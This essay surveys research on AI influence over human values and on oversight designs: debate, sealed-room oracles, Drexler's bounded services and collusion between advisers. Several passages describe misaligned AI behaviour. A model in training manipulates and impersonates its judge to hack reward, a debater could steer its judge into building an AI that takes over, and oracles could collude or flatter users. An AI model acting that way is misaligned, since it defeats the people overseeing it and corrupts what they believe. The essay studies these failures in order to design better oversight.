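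*Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress in a narrower way that is easier to measure, as doing better by a fixed moral objective with limited resources. It does not assume that everyone will converge on one correct morality. By this definition, a hospital that treats more patients fairly with the same number of beds has made progress. But the definition does not establish whether the planner's change of heart was progress, because the objective itself changed.

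Wei Dai's argument does not depend on moral realism. An anti-realist can also worry that people will get stuck with values they would have given up if they had kept listening to one another. The argument fails only for someone who defines progress as whatever later generations approve of. That person would have to call it progress if an AI changed what everyone approved of, which is a good reason to reject the definition.

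### When protection prevents improvement

People could try to prevent corruption by shielding themselves from influence. In 2018 Wei Dai pointed out that this is much easier for people who are certain of their values. Someone who is sure that only the glory of their god matters, or only technological advance, has no need for further moral development, so they can tell their AI to block any message that might change their values. People who are unsure what matters cannot do this, because a blocked message might contain the argument they need.

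The attacker's AI also has an easier task, because it can check whether a person has adopted the intended values and learn from the result. The defender's AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody has a reliable test for that. In a world where many AIs compete to influence people, simple values held with certainty could displace doubt, even if nobody has a good argument for them. A complete defence would require cutting off all contact, even with other people, since they might be repeating what another AI had told them.

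Suppose an eighteenth-century slave owner had an AI assistant that blocked every message likely to change his values. By his own standards at the time, the assistant would have worked perfectly, even though it would have blocked abolitionist pamphlets and the testimony of people who had escaped slavery along with messages from swindlers and fanatics.

Philosophers have discussed a gentler version of this assistant that helps people apply their own moral principles. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) objects that an assistant limited to principles its user already accepts can hardly improve the user morally. It concludes that the assistant should expose people to moral reasoning that is both correct and convincing. Only whether the reasoning convinces people is easy to observe, and that is weak evidence that it is correct, since Lyu and colleagues' two chatbots strengthened rival principles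 about equally well.

Developers face the same difficulty when they decide which moral conclusions an AI may reach. A podcast interview from the research organisation Forethought discusses how rejecting moral conclusions that seem "weird" could lock in something mediocre, and whether people could even recognise an AI that was better at philosophy than they are. A rule against strange conclusions would catch many crude errors, but in most past societies it would probably also have ruled out concern for animals.

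It seems better to let people hear unfamiliar arguments but have them wait before acting on them in ways that are hard to reverse. The charity's operator could read the argument about fish and discuss it with colleagues for a few months before changing what the charity funds. A mistaken moral view does less damage while people can still give it up. The worst outcome is value lock-in, in which a society can no longer revise its values.

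### Teaching a model a moving target

Developers might cause lock-in by training AI on the values of their own time, which the AI then reinforces in its users. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to build a set of tests for this danger. They used historical texts from 1221 to 2022 to train a large and a small language model for each of nine centuries. They used each century's models to represent the people of that century, and described each model's values with 19 numbers.

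The researchers set three tasks for training methods. The first was to keep up with values as they changed, and the second was to predict where they would go. In the third and most ambitious task, the AI and a simulated stand-in for humanity influenced each other from century to century, and the researchers measured whether the stand-in's values ended up closer to or further from those of later centuries.

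Predicting the future by extending past trends did not clearly help. On the mutual influence task, the best method that did this scored 39.0, and the best method that only kept up with current values scored 38.6. On the prediction task, the scores were 31.3 and 31.7, respectively. Two attempts at extending trends failed completely because training broke the model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues called the results exploratory and acknowledged that their models could reflect historical values only to a limited extent. Nearly all the texts were in English.

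The researchers wanted to avoid assuming which direction of change was better, but they scored progress by similarity to later centuries. If a later century had adopted a cruel practice, an AI that anticipated it would have scored well. Someone still has to judge which changes in the historical record were improvements.

### When people and models learn from each other

A year later, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) modelled the feedback loop directly. Suppose 100 hospital planners and one AI are estimating how many beds a new ward will need. At each step, every planner makes a separate, slightly inaccurate measurement and reads the AI's estimate. The AI then updates its estimate from what the planners believe. The planners treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence again.

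Let N be the number of planners plus the AI. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each planner's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each planner gives to the AI's. Confidence that passes from the AI to the planners and back comes back multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If λ₁ is 0.1 and λ₂ is 0.2, this is 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2, so confidence doubles with every two-step round trip. After ten round trips, the confidence from the earliest measurements has grown about a thousandfold, while each planner has made only about 20 measurements, too few to offset that growth.

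Qiu, He and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges on the true value, μ, with probability 1 if the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is greater. In their simulations, groups found the true value when the product was 0.9 and settled confidently on false values when it was 1.1. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 if both weights are above 0.1, which is not a high level of trust. But people usually give each person less weight in a larger group, so a billion users would not automatically become locked into false beliefs.

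A probability of zero means that the group never settles on exactly the right value, but its error could be small or large. If the planners' early measurements have independent errors, as the model assumes, their average could be quite close to μ. The damage would be greater if everyone made similar mistakes at first that later experience would have corrected. A moral blind spot shared by a whole generation could be such a mistake, though the calculation applies to values only if there is a correct answer for people to approach.

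To see how the loop might work in ordinary language, the researchers had 100 copies of a small GPT model hold opinions on a contested topic and repeatedly consult an "authority", another copy that only summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics tested, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group moved toward one end of the scale. On one topic, opinions that had started in two opposing camps were almost identical after 200 rounds. This shows that such a loop can create agreement without new evidence. But the researchers told the copies how far to trust the authority, and every copy came from the same model, so real people would probably disagree for longer.

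Qiu, He and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, as the researchers had predicted. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of variety suggested a decline after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

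The timing is suggestive, but what people type into a chatbot is an indirect measure of their values. Someone who starts using a new version mostly for essays on one political topic will send less varied messages even if their views haven't changed. Qiu, He and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. They recommend randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users. AI companies could run much larger experiments with their own chatbots.

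An AI with good values could also make a society's values worse without trying to influence what anyone believes. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people can let a moral AI limit what they are able to do. This makes their promise to cooperate credible, so conditional cooperators, who are willing to cooperate with a trustworthy partner, do so. But it also gives selfish people a material advantage, so the share of conditional cooperators falls over time, and eventually people stop using the moral AI. If people can refuse to deal with one another, the AI can sustain cooperation without this decline, although selfishness still prevails in some of the model's outcomes.

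## Using a second AI to expose manipulation by the first

An operator who asks an oracle to criticise its own answers may have to search through hundreds of plausible objections. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed leaving this search to a second AI that is rewarded for beating the first in a debate. The second AI can be a copy of the first, so unlike a simple filter, it is as capable as the system it checks. The operator also doesn't have to trust its goodwill, because exposing the first AI's mistakes helps it win.

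### One line of argument

Both AIs receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and only that AI earns reward.

In Irving and colleagues' example, two AIs debate where a human judge should go on holiday. The first recommends Alaska and the second recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument rather than a full comparison of the two places. If both debaters are strong, this is enough to decide on, because either would have raised a better objection if it had one.

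A debate can also settle questions that the judge could never check directly. Suppose an AI claims there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. Its opponent disagrees, so the first AI must give a count for each half of the range, and the opponent picks a half where the count is wrong. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one AI, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

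"AI safety via debate" tested debate between two AIs on images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when those pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time, or 74.4 per cent if the dishonest one did not have to commit to one false answer in advance. The result shows that honesty can have an advantage, but the debaters could not fake a pixel, and the classifier had no feelings or loyalties for them to exploit.

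Debate removes one motive that a single AI in the sealed room has to manipulate its operator. A single AI scores higher if its operator becomes more generous, but two debaters split a fixed reward, so general generosity helps neither. Cohen thought a powerful opponent might make an operator less likely to become devoted to an AI. Each debater can still gain by making the judge favour its own side. To prevent this, debate relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For manipulation, this means that misleading a judge has to be harder than showing the judge how the trick works.

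### A motive to act outside the debate

In 2019 Wei Dai asked Cohen whether debate had the safety property Cohen claimed for his own design, that the AI has no reason to seek power in the outside world. Cohen said it did not, because either debater could gain by persuading the judge to build another AI that would take over the world, replace the judge and declare that debater the winner. The opponent would have a reason to expose the plan, but also a reason to try the same thing.

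Wei Dai suggested putting the debaters and the judge in a sealed room and ending the debate when the door opens. *The “AI Debate” Debate* makes the same proposal. If the judge leaves to run a program that a debater wrote, the program can't change the result, which is already final. Cohen thought the combined design would also need a human to do the exploring, and something to stop the AIs from learning a model of the world in which outside events still affect the score. But the room doesn't protect the judge, who still has to read what both debaters write.

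### A warning that the judge cannot check

Wei Dai then described a case in which reading the debate is itself dangerous. Debater A tells the judge that B is attacking the judge's mind, and that the judge will lose control of their own decisions if they read any more from B. This may be true, but A may also be losing the debate and may have mixed its own attack into the warning. The judge cannot read B's response without taking the risk A described.

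Cohen first suggested that if A raised the alarm about an attack by B, the judge should stop reading B and draw lots, with A having a 25 per cent chance of winning. The low chance discourages false alarms, because a debater with an even chance of winning would do worse by raising one. Wei Dai pointed out that the rule also rewards real attacks. If B attacks and A raises the alarm, B wins 75 per cent of the time, even if A has convinced the judge that the attack was real. If A says nothing, the attack succeeds and B wins.

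Raising A's chance reverses the problem. Suppose each debater would win half the time by arguing honestly.

| A's chance of winning after an alarm | B's chance if it attacks and A raises the alarm | A's chance if it raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 25% | 75% |

At 75 per cent, B has no reason to attack, but either debater can improve its chances by raising a false alarm before the other does.

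A figure of 50 per cent solves both problems only while the debaters are level. If A is losing, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, a false alarm raises that chance to 50. If A is winning, with an 80 per cent chance, B can raise its own chance from 20 to 50 by attacking. More generally, let w be A's chance of winning after an alarm and q its chance if both sides argue honestly. A gains from a false alarm when w is greater than q, and B gains from an attack when w is less than q. No fixed w can equal q in every debate. Giving both debaters nothing after an alarm would not help, because a debater under attack would then lose whether or not it warned the judge.

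In Cohen's revised answer, the judge should keep reading and require A to show in words what is wrong with B's statements. If A succeeds, B loses. This removes the lottery, but Cohen acknowledged that it works only if, for two AIs of equal ability, exposing an attack is easier than carrying it out.

Wei Dai answered that this assumption rules out a large class of weaknesses that a judge might have, and gave the example of a buffer overflow. Some programs have a fault that lets an incoming message spill out of the memory set aside for it and overwrite the program's own instructions. The sender can then take control as soon as the program reads the message, so a warning afterwards is useless. If human judges have a weakness like this, A has no time to explain anything. Wei Dai found no argument in the 2018 paper that human judges lack such a weakness, and Cohen had little to add.

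Irving and colleagues think one short sentence is unlikely to take over a judge's mind, so they recommend keeping statements short enough that an attack would need many of them, which gives the opponent time to point it out. In a later forum discussion, Christiano, a co-author, thought short statements would help but not fix the problem, and said he was "not sold on debate" as a defence against this kind of attack. Short statements can also favour qualities that are easy to explain. In Wei Dai's example, two AIs each write a program and can make only brief points about it. They would do better to make the program small or fast than to design it well, because good design takes longer to explain.

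In the persuasion experiments, AIs changed people's minds over several minutes, which gives some reason to doubt that a text could work like a buffer overflow. But those models were far weaker than the AI Wei Dai had in mind. A change in values would probably be slow as well, so B would have time to warn the operator, but a warning may not be enough. Suppose B warns a hospital planner that A is leading him to care less about very old patients. A can agree and say that the planner used to give them too much weight. If the planner already half believes this, B has exposed the change without giving him a reason to reject it.

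### Arguments that nobody can refute in time

A dishonest debater may be able to win without attacking the judge. In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues studied how non-experts could get correct answers from experts (*Writeup*). They had people debate physics questions with surprising answers. A debater defending a wrong answer could build a long, complicated argument that the honest debater could not answer briefly, even when both knew it contained a mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

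Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. If the honest debater has to name the faulty step, it can only guess, with a 1% chance of being right.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only says how probable each claim is. The prover then has to choose a claim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If an argument has 100 steps and one of them is wrong, the estimator can give each step a probability of 99 per cent. Those estimates predict one mistake in the 100 steps, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The prover cannot show that any of the estimates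 is wrong, because it doesn't know where the mistake is either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, without needing much more computation than the prover uses. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any dishonest estimator if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on very small changes in the probabilities of its parts. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be right is not stable, because lowering each step's probability from 100 to 99 per cent undermines it. The judge would therefore reject some correct arguments, which is reasonable if accepting a false one could be disastrous. The original proof contained an error, which three of the researchers corrected in a version dated July 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) builds on this work with a protocol designed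 to be close to the best possible for each individual question.

The proof treats human judgement as a fixed function that answers small questions. This is a natural way to study complexity, but it assumes the debate doesn't change the judge. If a statement changes how the judge answers a later question, the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem therefore covers arguments that are too complicated to check, but not a debater that manipulates the person checking them.

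### Human judges

The first experiments with human judges gave mixed results. In 2022, researchers found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about a long text they had not read. Longer debates did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge, and judges were more accurate after a debate than after consulting one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a similar benefit from training AI debaters against copies of themselves.

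Newer experiments test people who already have an opinion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single AI adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

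The improvement is encouraging, but these judges began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and ended not far above it. A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. To test whether the correction carried over, Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on that claim rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but this difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that debate changes people's wider beliefs.

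To test manipulation directly, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had AIs write 68 debates about detective stories (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). One side argued that the real culprit was guilty, and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a weakness in human judgement: logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length, or repeated emphasis on information the judge had seen first. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a bonus if they named the culprit.

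The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a plausible range from 2.9 to 14.2. Only 30 per cent of participants could say afterwards which side had used one. Of those who could, 48 per cent had chosen that side, compared with 63 per cent of the others. Speaking order had an even larger effect. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second.

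These results show that an opponent's presence doesn't make judges immune to rhetoric. The experiment did not test whether exposing a trick works, because Liu and colleagues left the other side's statements unchanged from the original debate. The opponent therefore had no chance to notice the manipulation and point it out, which debate relies on it to do. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller. People who noticed the trick seemed to discount it, so it would be worth running a version in which the opponent points it out.

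### AI judges and debate training

The operator would be safer from manipulation if an AI judged the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it correctly 70.1 per cent of the time after a debate, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time. An AI judge can also start each debate with no memory of earlier ones, so nothing it reads changes it permanently. But Carro and colleagues found that debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although the fall could be due to chance.

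Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model as well as to help a judge. RLAIF is training in which another AI provides the reward. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the comparison condition, one AI wrote a solution and received a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate condition, a second AI wrote a critique before the judge decided. If the judge's votes gave the first AI a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r.

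Without a critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge. It used an authoritative tone, declared problems faulty, and wrote comments pretending to be the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge about 90 per cent of the time. The judge's reports shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less accurate while the model's reward kept rising. With a critic, the model did not develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty. The judge also stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 without one, compared with 77.3 when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, accuracy held up with a critic but declined without one.

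This is the best evidence so far that an opponent can keep an AI from learning to mislead its judge, but each critique was limited to at most 150 words. In early trials without this important limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably produce a critic that manipulates the judge unless designers restrict it. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting the first AI reply made up for much of the damage.

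In another test, the critic earned a reward for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned to convince the judge only slowly. Refuting a claim can therefore be hard even for a critic that knows the claim is false, and even in mathematics, where the critic can point to a specific mistake.

The advantage may also shrink as AIs improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight game. For a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the AI grew stronger. If that trend continues, all four would succeed least often against a confined superintelligence.

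### Verdicts and values

None of these experiments measured whether a debate changed its judge's values. Carro and colleagues came closest when they checked whether a correction affected other beliefs, but those beliefs were factual. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and found that AIs were most persuasive when arguing for positions they already held. But its judges were AIs playing assigned characters, such as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The researchers set the judges' values in the instructions and measured which debater persuaded them. Kenton and colleagues name value judgements among the tasks where debate may work differently, because the judge has no definite answer to check a persuasive argument against.

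In 2018, Irving and colleagues asked whether debate could lead people to give up mistaken moral views. It could also lead them to adopt worse ones, because an opposing AI protects the judge's values only when it gains by doing so. Suppose two AIs debate how a hospital should allocate its beds, and both argue entirely in terms of cost because the planner judging the debate finds figures convincing. Neither AI gains by objecting to this, and after a year of such debates the planner may think of patients mainly as costs, even if the better argument won every time.

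Researchers could test for this with existing methods. They could ask people to judge moral debates every week for several months, give them a standard values questionnaire before, during and a month after this period, and compare their answers with those of people who consulted a single AI or none. They could also vary whether the opposing debater points out attempts to shift the judge's values, to see whether exposing an attempt is enough to keep it from working.

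## Dividing advanced AI into bounded services

Oracles, sealed rooms and debates are meant to let people safely consult a very capable AI that nobody trusts. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that nobody needs to build such an AI. In his model, called Comprehensive AI Services, people get the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of systems, each of which performs a bounded task and has no broad goals of its own.

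### Limiting the task

Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task with limits on its output, resources and time. Drexler's favourite example is machine translation. To translate very well, a program would need to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, and Drexler sees no reason to keep it ignorant of them. However much it knows, its task is only to translate the text it is given, and owning more computers next year would not improve today's translation.

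Boxing limits what a system can reach because the system may try to reach further, whereas Drexler limits the task so that reaching further has no use. Around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued to him that even a narrow goal, such as playing the best possible game of chess, could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Drexler answers that this holds only for goals without limits on time and scope. A program that has one minute and one computer to choose a move gains nothing from a plan that takes a year. Shah notes that a far-reaching step is still worth taking if it pays off before the time runs out.

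The services are comprehensive because one of them creates new services. If a hospital needs a system for scheduling operations and none exists, a development service builds one. The collection could therefore come to perform any task, although no single service could perform them all. AI research would also become a set of services, so the technology could improve very quickly without any system rewriting itself.

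Drexler applies this to a well-known thought experiment in which someone tells a superintelligent AI to cure cancer and it steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. He thinks nobody would organise the work that way. Separate systems, none of which had curing cancer as its goal, would develop laboratory techniques, model cells, run experiments and compare proposals for funding. Doctors, patients and regulators would keep their existing legal roles.

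Drexler doesn't present this as a complete solution. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that good services would make a dangerous agent easier to build. People would also still need to talk to some of these systems. An engineer who wants help with a design needs a system that can discuss what to build, predict how the design will perform and explain its proposals. Drexler acknowledges that oracles look dangerous because they combine these abilities to model the world, make plans and talk to people. He therefore needs a way for a system to give good advice without trying to get it accepted.

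### Advice that need not persuade

Drexler distinguishes between optimising advice to produce a result and optimising it to produce a result, assuming the client follows it. The two objectives reward different behaviour.

Suppose a hospital planner asks an advisory system how to shorten waiting times. Plan A would cut the average wait by 10 days, but the staff would dislike it, and the planner will probably turn it down. Plan B would cut the wait by only 6 days but is easier to accept. If the planner rejects the advice, waiting times stay the same. The system could also recommend plan A without mentioning the staff's objections.

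| Advice | Reduction if the planner follows it | Chance that the planner follows it | Score for results | Score for results if followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, described fairly | 10 days | 30% | 3.0 | 10 |
| Plan B, described fairly | 6 days | 80% | 4.8 | 6 |
| Plan A, objections left out | 10 days | 90% | 9.0 | 10 |

Let V be the reduction that a plan achieves and P the chance that the planner follows the advice. A system optimised for results maximises P × V, which is higher for the weaker plan B than for plan A described honestly, and highest for plan A described misleadingly. Drexler expects such a system, at a minimum, to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks so that clients do what it considers best.

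A system optimised for results on the condition that its plan is accepted maximises only V, the value of those results. It recommends plan A and gains nothing by making the planner more likely to agree, because P, the probability of acceptance, is no longer part of the calculation. Drexler does not claim the argument is new, but the approach improves on rewarding an oracle for whatever happens after it speaks, and designers can use it without confining anyone to a sealed room.

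However, the fair and misleading accounts of plan A both score 10. The score gives the system no incentive either to mislead the planner or to be candid, so a habit left over from training could determine which account the planner reads. Designers would have to reward accurate descriptions separately or have another service describe the plan.

The argument also assumes that V depends on the plan and not on how the system presents it. If a planner who fully believes in plan A carries it out with more energy and saves 12 days instead of 10, the system gains by inspiring that belief. Designers could prevent this by scoring each plan as if a standard team had carried it out.

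If the system learns from records of clients who took its advice, it would have an incentive to influence who accepts. Suppose 50 well-staffed hospitals would each gain 10 days from a plan, and 50 short-staffed ones would each gain 2. If they all follow it, the average gain is 6 days. If the wording deters the short-staffed hospitals, the average among those that follow it rises to 10, although the plan is no better. To remove this incentive, designers need to know what would have happened at the hospitals that declined. They could find out with a trial in which hospitals agree beforehand to carry out whichever plan they are randomly assigned.

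Changes in values are harder to deal with. Suppose the score is how satisfied the planner feels a year later. Advice that leads the planner to care less about very old patients could make the planner more satisfied with a plan that serves those patients badly. Scoring only advice that the planner follows removes the reward for persuading the planner to accept it, but not the reward for changing what the planner later wants. Drexler's method is therefore safest for results that a stranger could measure, such as how many days patients wait, and has much the same limits as a counterfactual oracle that depends on an automatic scorer.

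Drexler also suggests asking for several options with their costs, benefits and risks, because people's preferences rarely reduce to a single number. He would judge them by the Pareto criterion, which rejects an option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This would rule out decoys, the clearly inferior options that salespeople use to make another look attractive. But if 40 plans pass and the planner sees only three, the choice of those three still has a lot of influence on the decision.

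### Competing for customers

Even if developers know how to build a neutral adviser, they may not find customers for it. Drexler warns that if developers compete and measure success by demand, "advice that maximizes appeal will often be harmful", just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. He says competition already favours systems that strongly manipulate people's choices, and he expects this to continue unless something counteracts it.

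This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose ten firms sell advice to hospitals, and one firm's system happens to flatter planners a little more than the others. If planners renew the contracts they enjoy, that firm grows and its rivals copy it. The market then rewards systems for pleasing their users, as users' ratings did in Williams and colleagues' experiments, even if every firm trains its system only on measured results.

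Drexler calls the products of such competition seductive services, which harm people who welcome them. His 2019 examples are addictive games, comfortable filter bubbles and messages designed to appeal whether or not they are true. He foresees "enormous scope for high-level AI systems to please the people they harm" and thinks that limiting the damage may raise intractable questions about values and policy. Making a game that keeps someone playing for one more hour is a bounded task with bounded resources, so bounding the task doesn't prevent this harm, which comes from what the customer or the company asked for.

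Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) describes a related worry that services will be better at measurable aims, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving a website's users real value. AI would then give more power to the people and companies whose aims are easy to measure. In the hospital, a service could cut waiting times long before anyone could define respectful treatment of old patients. Over the years, the planner might come to think mainly about waiting times.

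Drexler expects the leading concern to be people deliberately using AI to deceive others for profit and power. He thinks effective countermeasures will also need AI-enabled communication that influences large audiences. He may be right, but this defence is also risky, because whoever runs it would be influencing millions of people themselves. They would need some way to show that their own messages were honest.

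### Keeping oracles from colluding

If no single adviser is trustworthy, people can ask several and have others check the answers. The usual objection is that superintelligent systems would collude against the people who consult them. On a small scale, two low-bandwidth oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Drexler replies that collusion depends on conditions, most of which designers control. He listed five such conditions in 2019 and added a sixth, about communication, in a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

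| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The deception works even if some refuse to join | A single refusal spoils it |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Free communication | Few and limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions that are mostly hidden |
| Every system knows the circumstances | Systems lack facts they would need to coordinate |

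Drexler argues that the conditions on the right are also good engineering. Designers would have several different systems compete to propose answers, because competition gives better results. They would use a variety of critics to find bad answers, and any one critic could expose a deception. They would also use fixed models that remember nothing from one problem to the next, and give each model only the information its task requires. Adding more untrusted systems could then make the arrangement safer.

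The benefit depends heavily on how different the critics are. Suppose an answer is misleading, and each of ten critics has a 30 per cent chance of noticing. If they notice independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. If they are copies that always notice the same things, the chance is 70 per cent, the same as with one critic. Debate, which uses two AIs that may be copies of each other, meets fewer of Drexler's conditions, although the two AIs have opposed aims.

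Critics of the argument reply that systems far more capable than their designers might cooperate in a way the designers never thought of. The systems would not need to share any aims, as long as each could do better by cooperating than by exposing the others. Drexler considers a version in which every superintelligent system works out that others like it must exist and reasons its way to the same conspiracy. He answers that such systems would also work out that very different ones exist, some with the job of catching them, and that a joint deception was likely to fail. He quotes Christiano's remark that the case for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions".

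Drexler is right that nobody has shown collusion to be inevitable, but his list of helpful conditions does not show that designers can "readily" avoid it. The critics must also be rewarded more for exposing a deception than for joining it, and somebody has to decide whether a critic's complaint is correct. If the operator decides, a critic that is right must still persuade the operator.

Several systems can also push an operator the same way without colluding. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, models from three competing companies all moved people toward personal concerns, such as achievement, without being asked to. A planner who consulted all three would have found them in agreement, and a search for collusion would have found nothing because there was no deception for any of them to expose.

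### Predicting what people approve of

Drexler's other safeguard is a model that predicts whether people would approve of an action or event. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that AI systems can learn what people approve of by reading as well as by watching, because much of what people write is about what others do and how people feel about it. Drexler lists news, court records, advice columns, sitcoms and moral philosophy among the possible training materials. Volunteers could improve the model by inventing difficult cases to fool it.

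The approval model would check plans before anyone carried them out. If a research service proposed an experiment on people who had not consented, the model would predict an outcry and the plan would be stopped. The model would not have to foresee the plan's effects, because judging a described event is a different task from predicting it. It could catch a bad plan that was described honestly, but would miss harm that nobody had predicted.

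The model could also predict which actions would concern people, even when it could not tell whether they would approve. Drexler suggests that a system ask for human advice in such cases. Closing a ward for the very old would certainly concern people, so a planning service should ask someone even if it guesses that they would approve. This is a sensible way to save the operator's attention for decisions that need it. Drexler thinks approval may be fairly easy to define for self-driving cars, but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

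An approval model learns what people do approve of, not what they ought to approve of or would approve of after careful thought, so it also picks up any changes in their values. Suppose a checking service blocks any plan it predicts most people would reject. In its first year, 30 per cent of people would accept a rule that ranks very old patients lower. After a decade of AI advice, 55 per cent would. If developers retrain the service every year on new opinions, it will block the rule at first and allow it later, even though its predictions are accurate throughout.

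If developers never retrain the system, it will continue to reflect the opinions people held in its first year, including any blind spots they have since overcome. Developers could keep both the old and retrained versions and compare them. When the two versions assess a plan differently, people would at least learn that opinion had shifted and on what subject, though they would still have to decide whether the shift was an improvement.

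Shah raised a different danger in the discussion under his summary. If the approval model were itself an agent that pursued accuracy by any means, it might manipulate people to make their approval easier to predict. A model trained on a fixed set of texts has no such incentive, because nothing it does can change those texts. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a model in training learned to win over the AI that judged its work, and a planning service rewarded for predicted approval might learn to win over the approval model in the same way.

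### The person between the services

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* divides a large undertaking into four roles. Competing AI models propose plans, people choose among them with the help of AI critics, specialised agents carry out the chosen plans, and other systems monitor the work and report to people. People therefore keep the most important decisions. Drexler argues that competitive pressure gives people little reason to hand these decisions to AI, since an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and strategic choices usually leave people time to think.

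Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) disputes this. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. Owners would then join the services into one system and might give it an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. A company could also keep its executive in name, but an executive who always approves the first option on the list provides little check on the AI.

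Ngo objects more broadly that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, while writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. If many services need the same abilities, it may also be cheaper to build one system with all of them.

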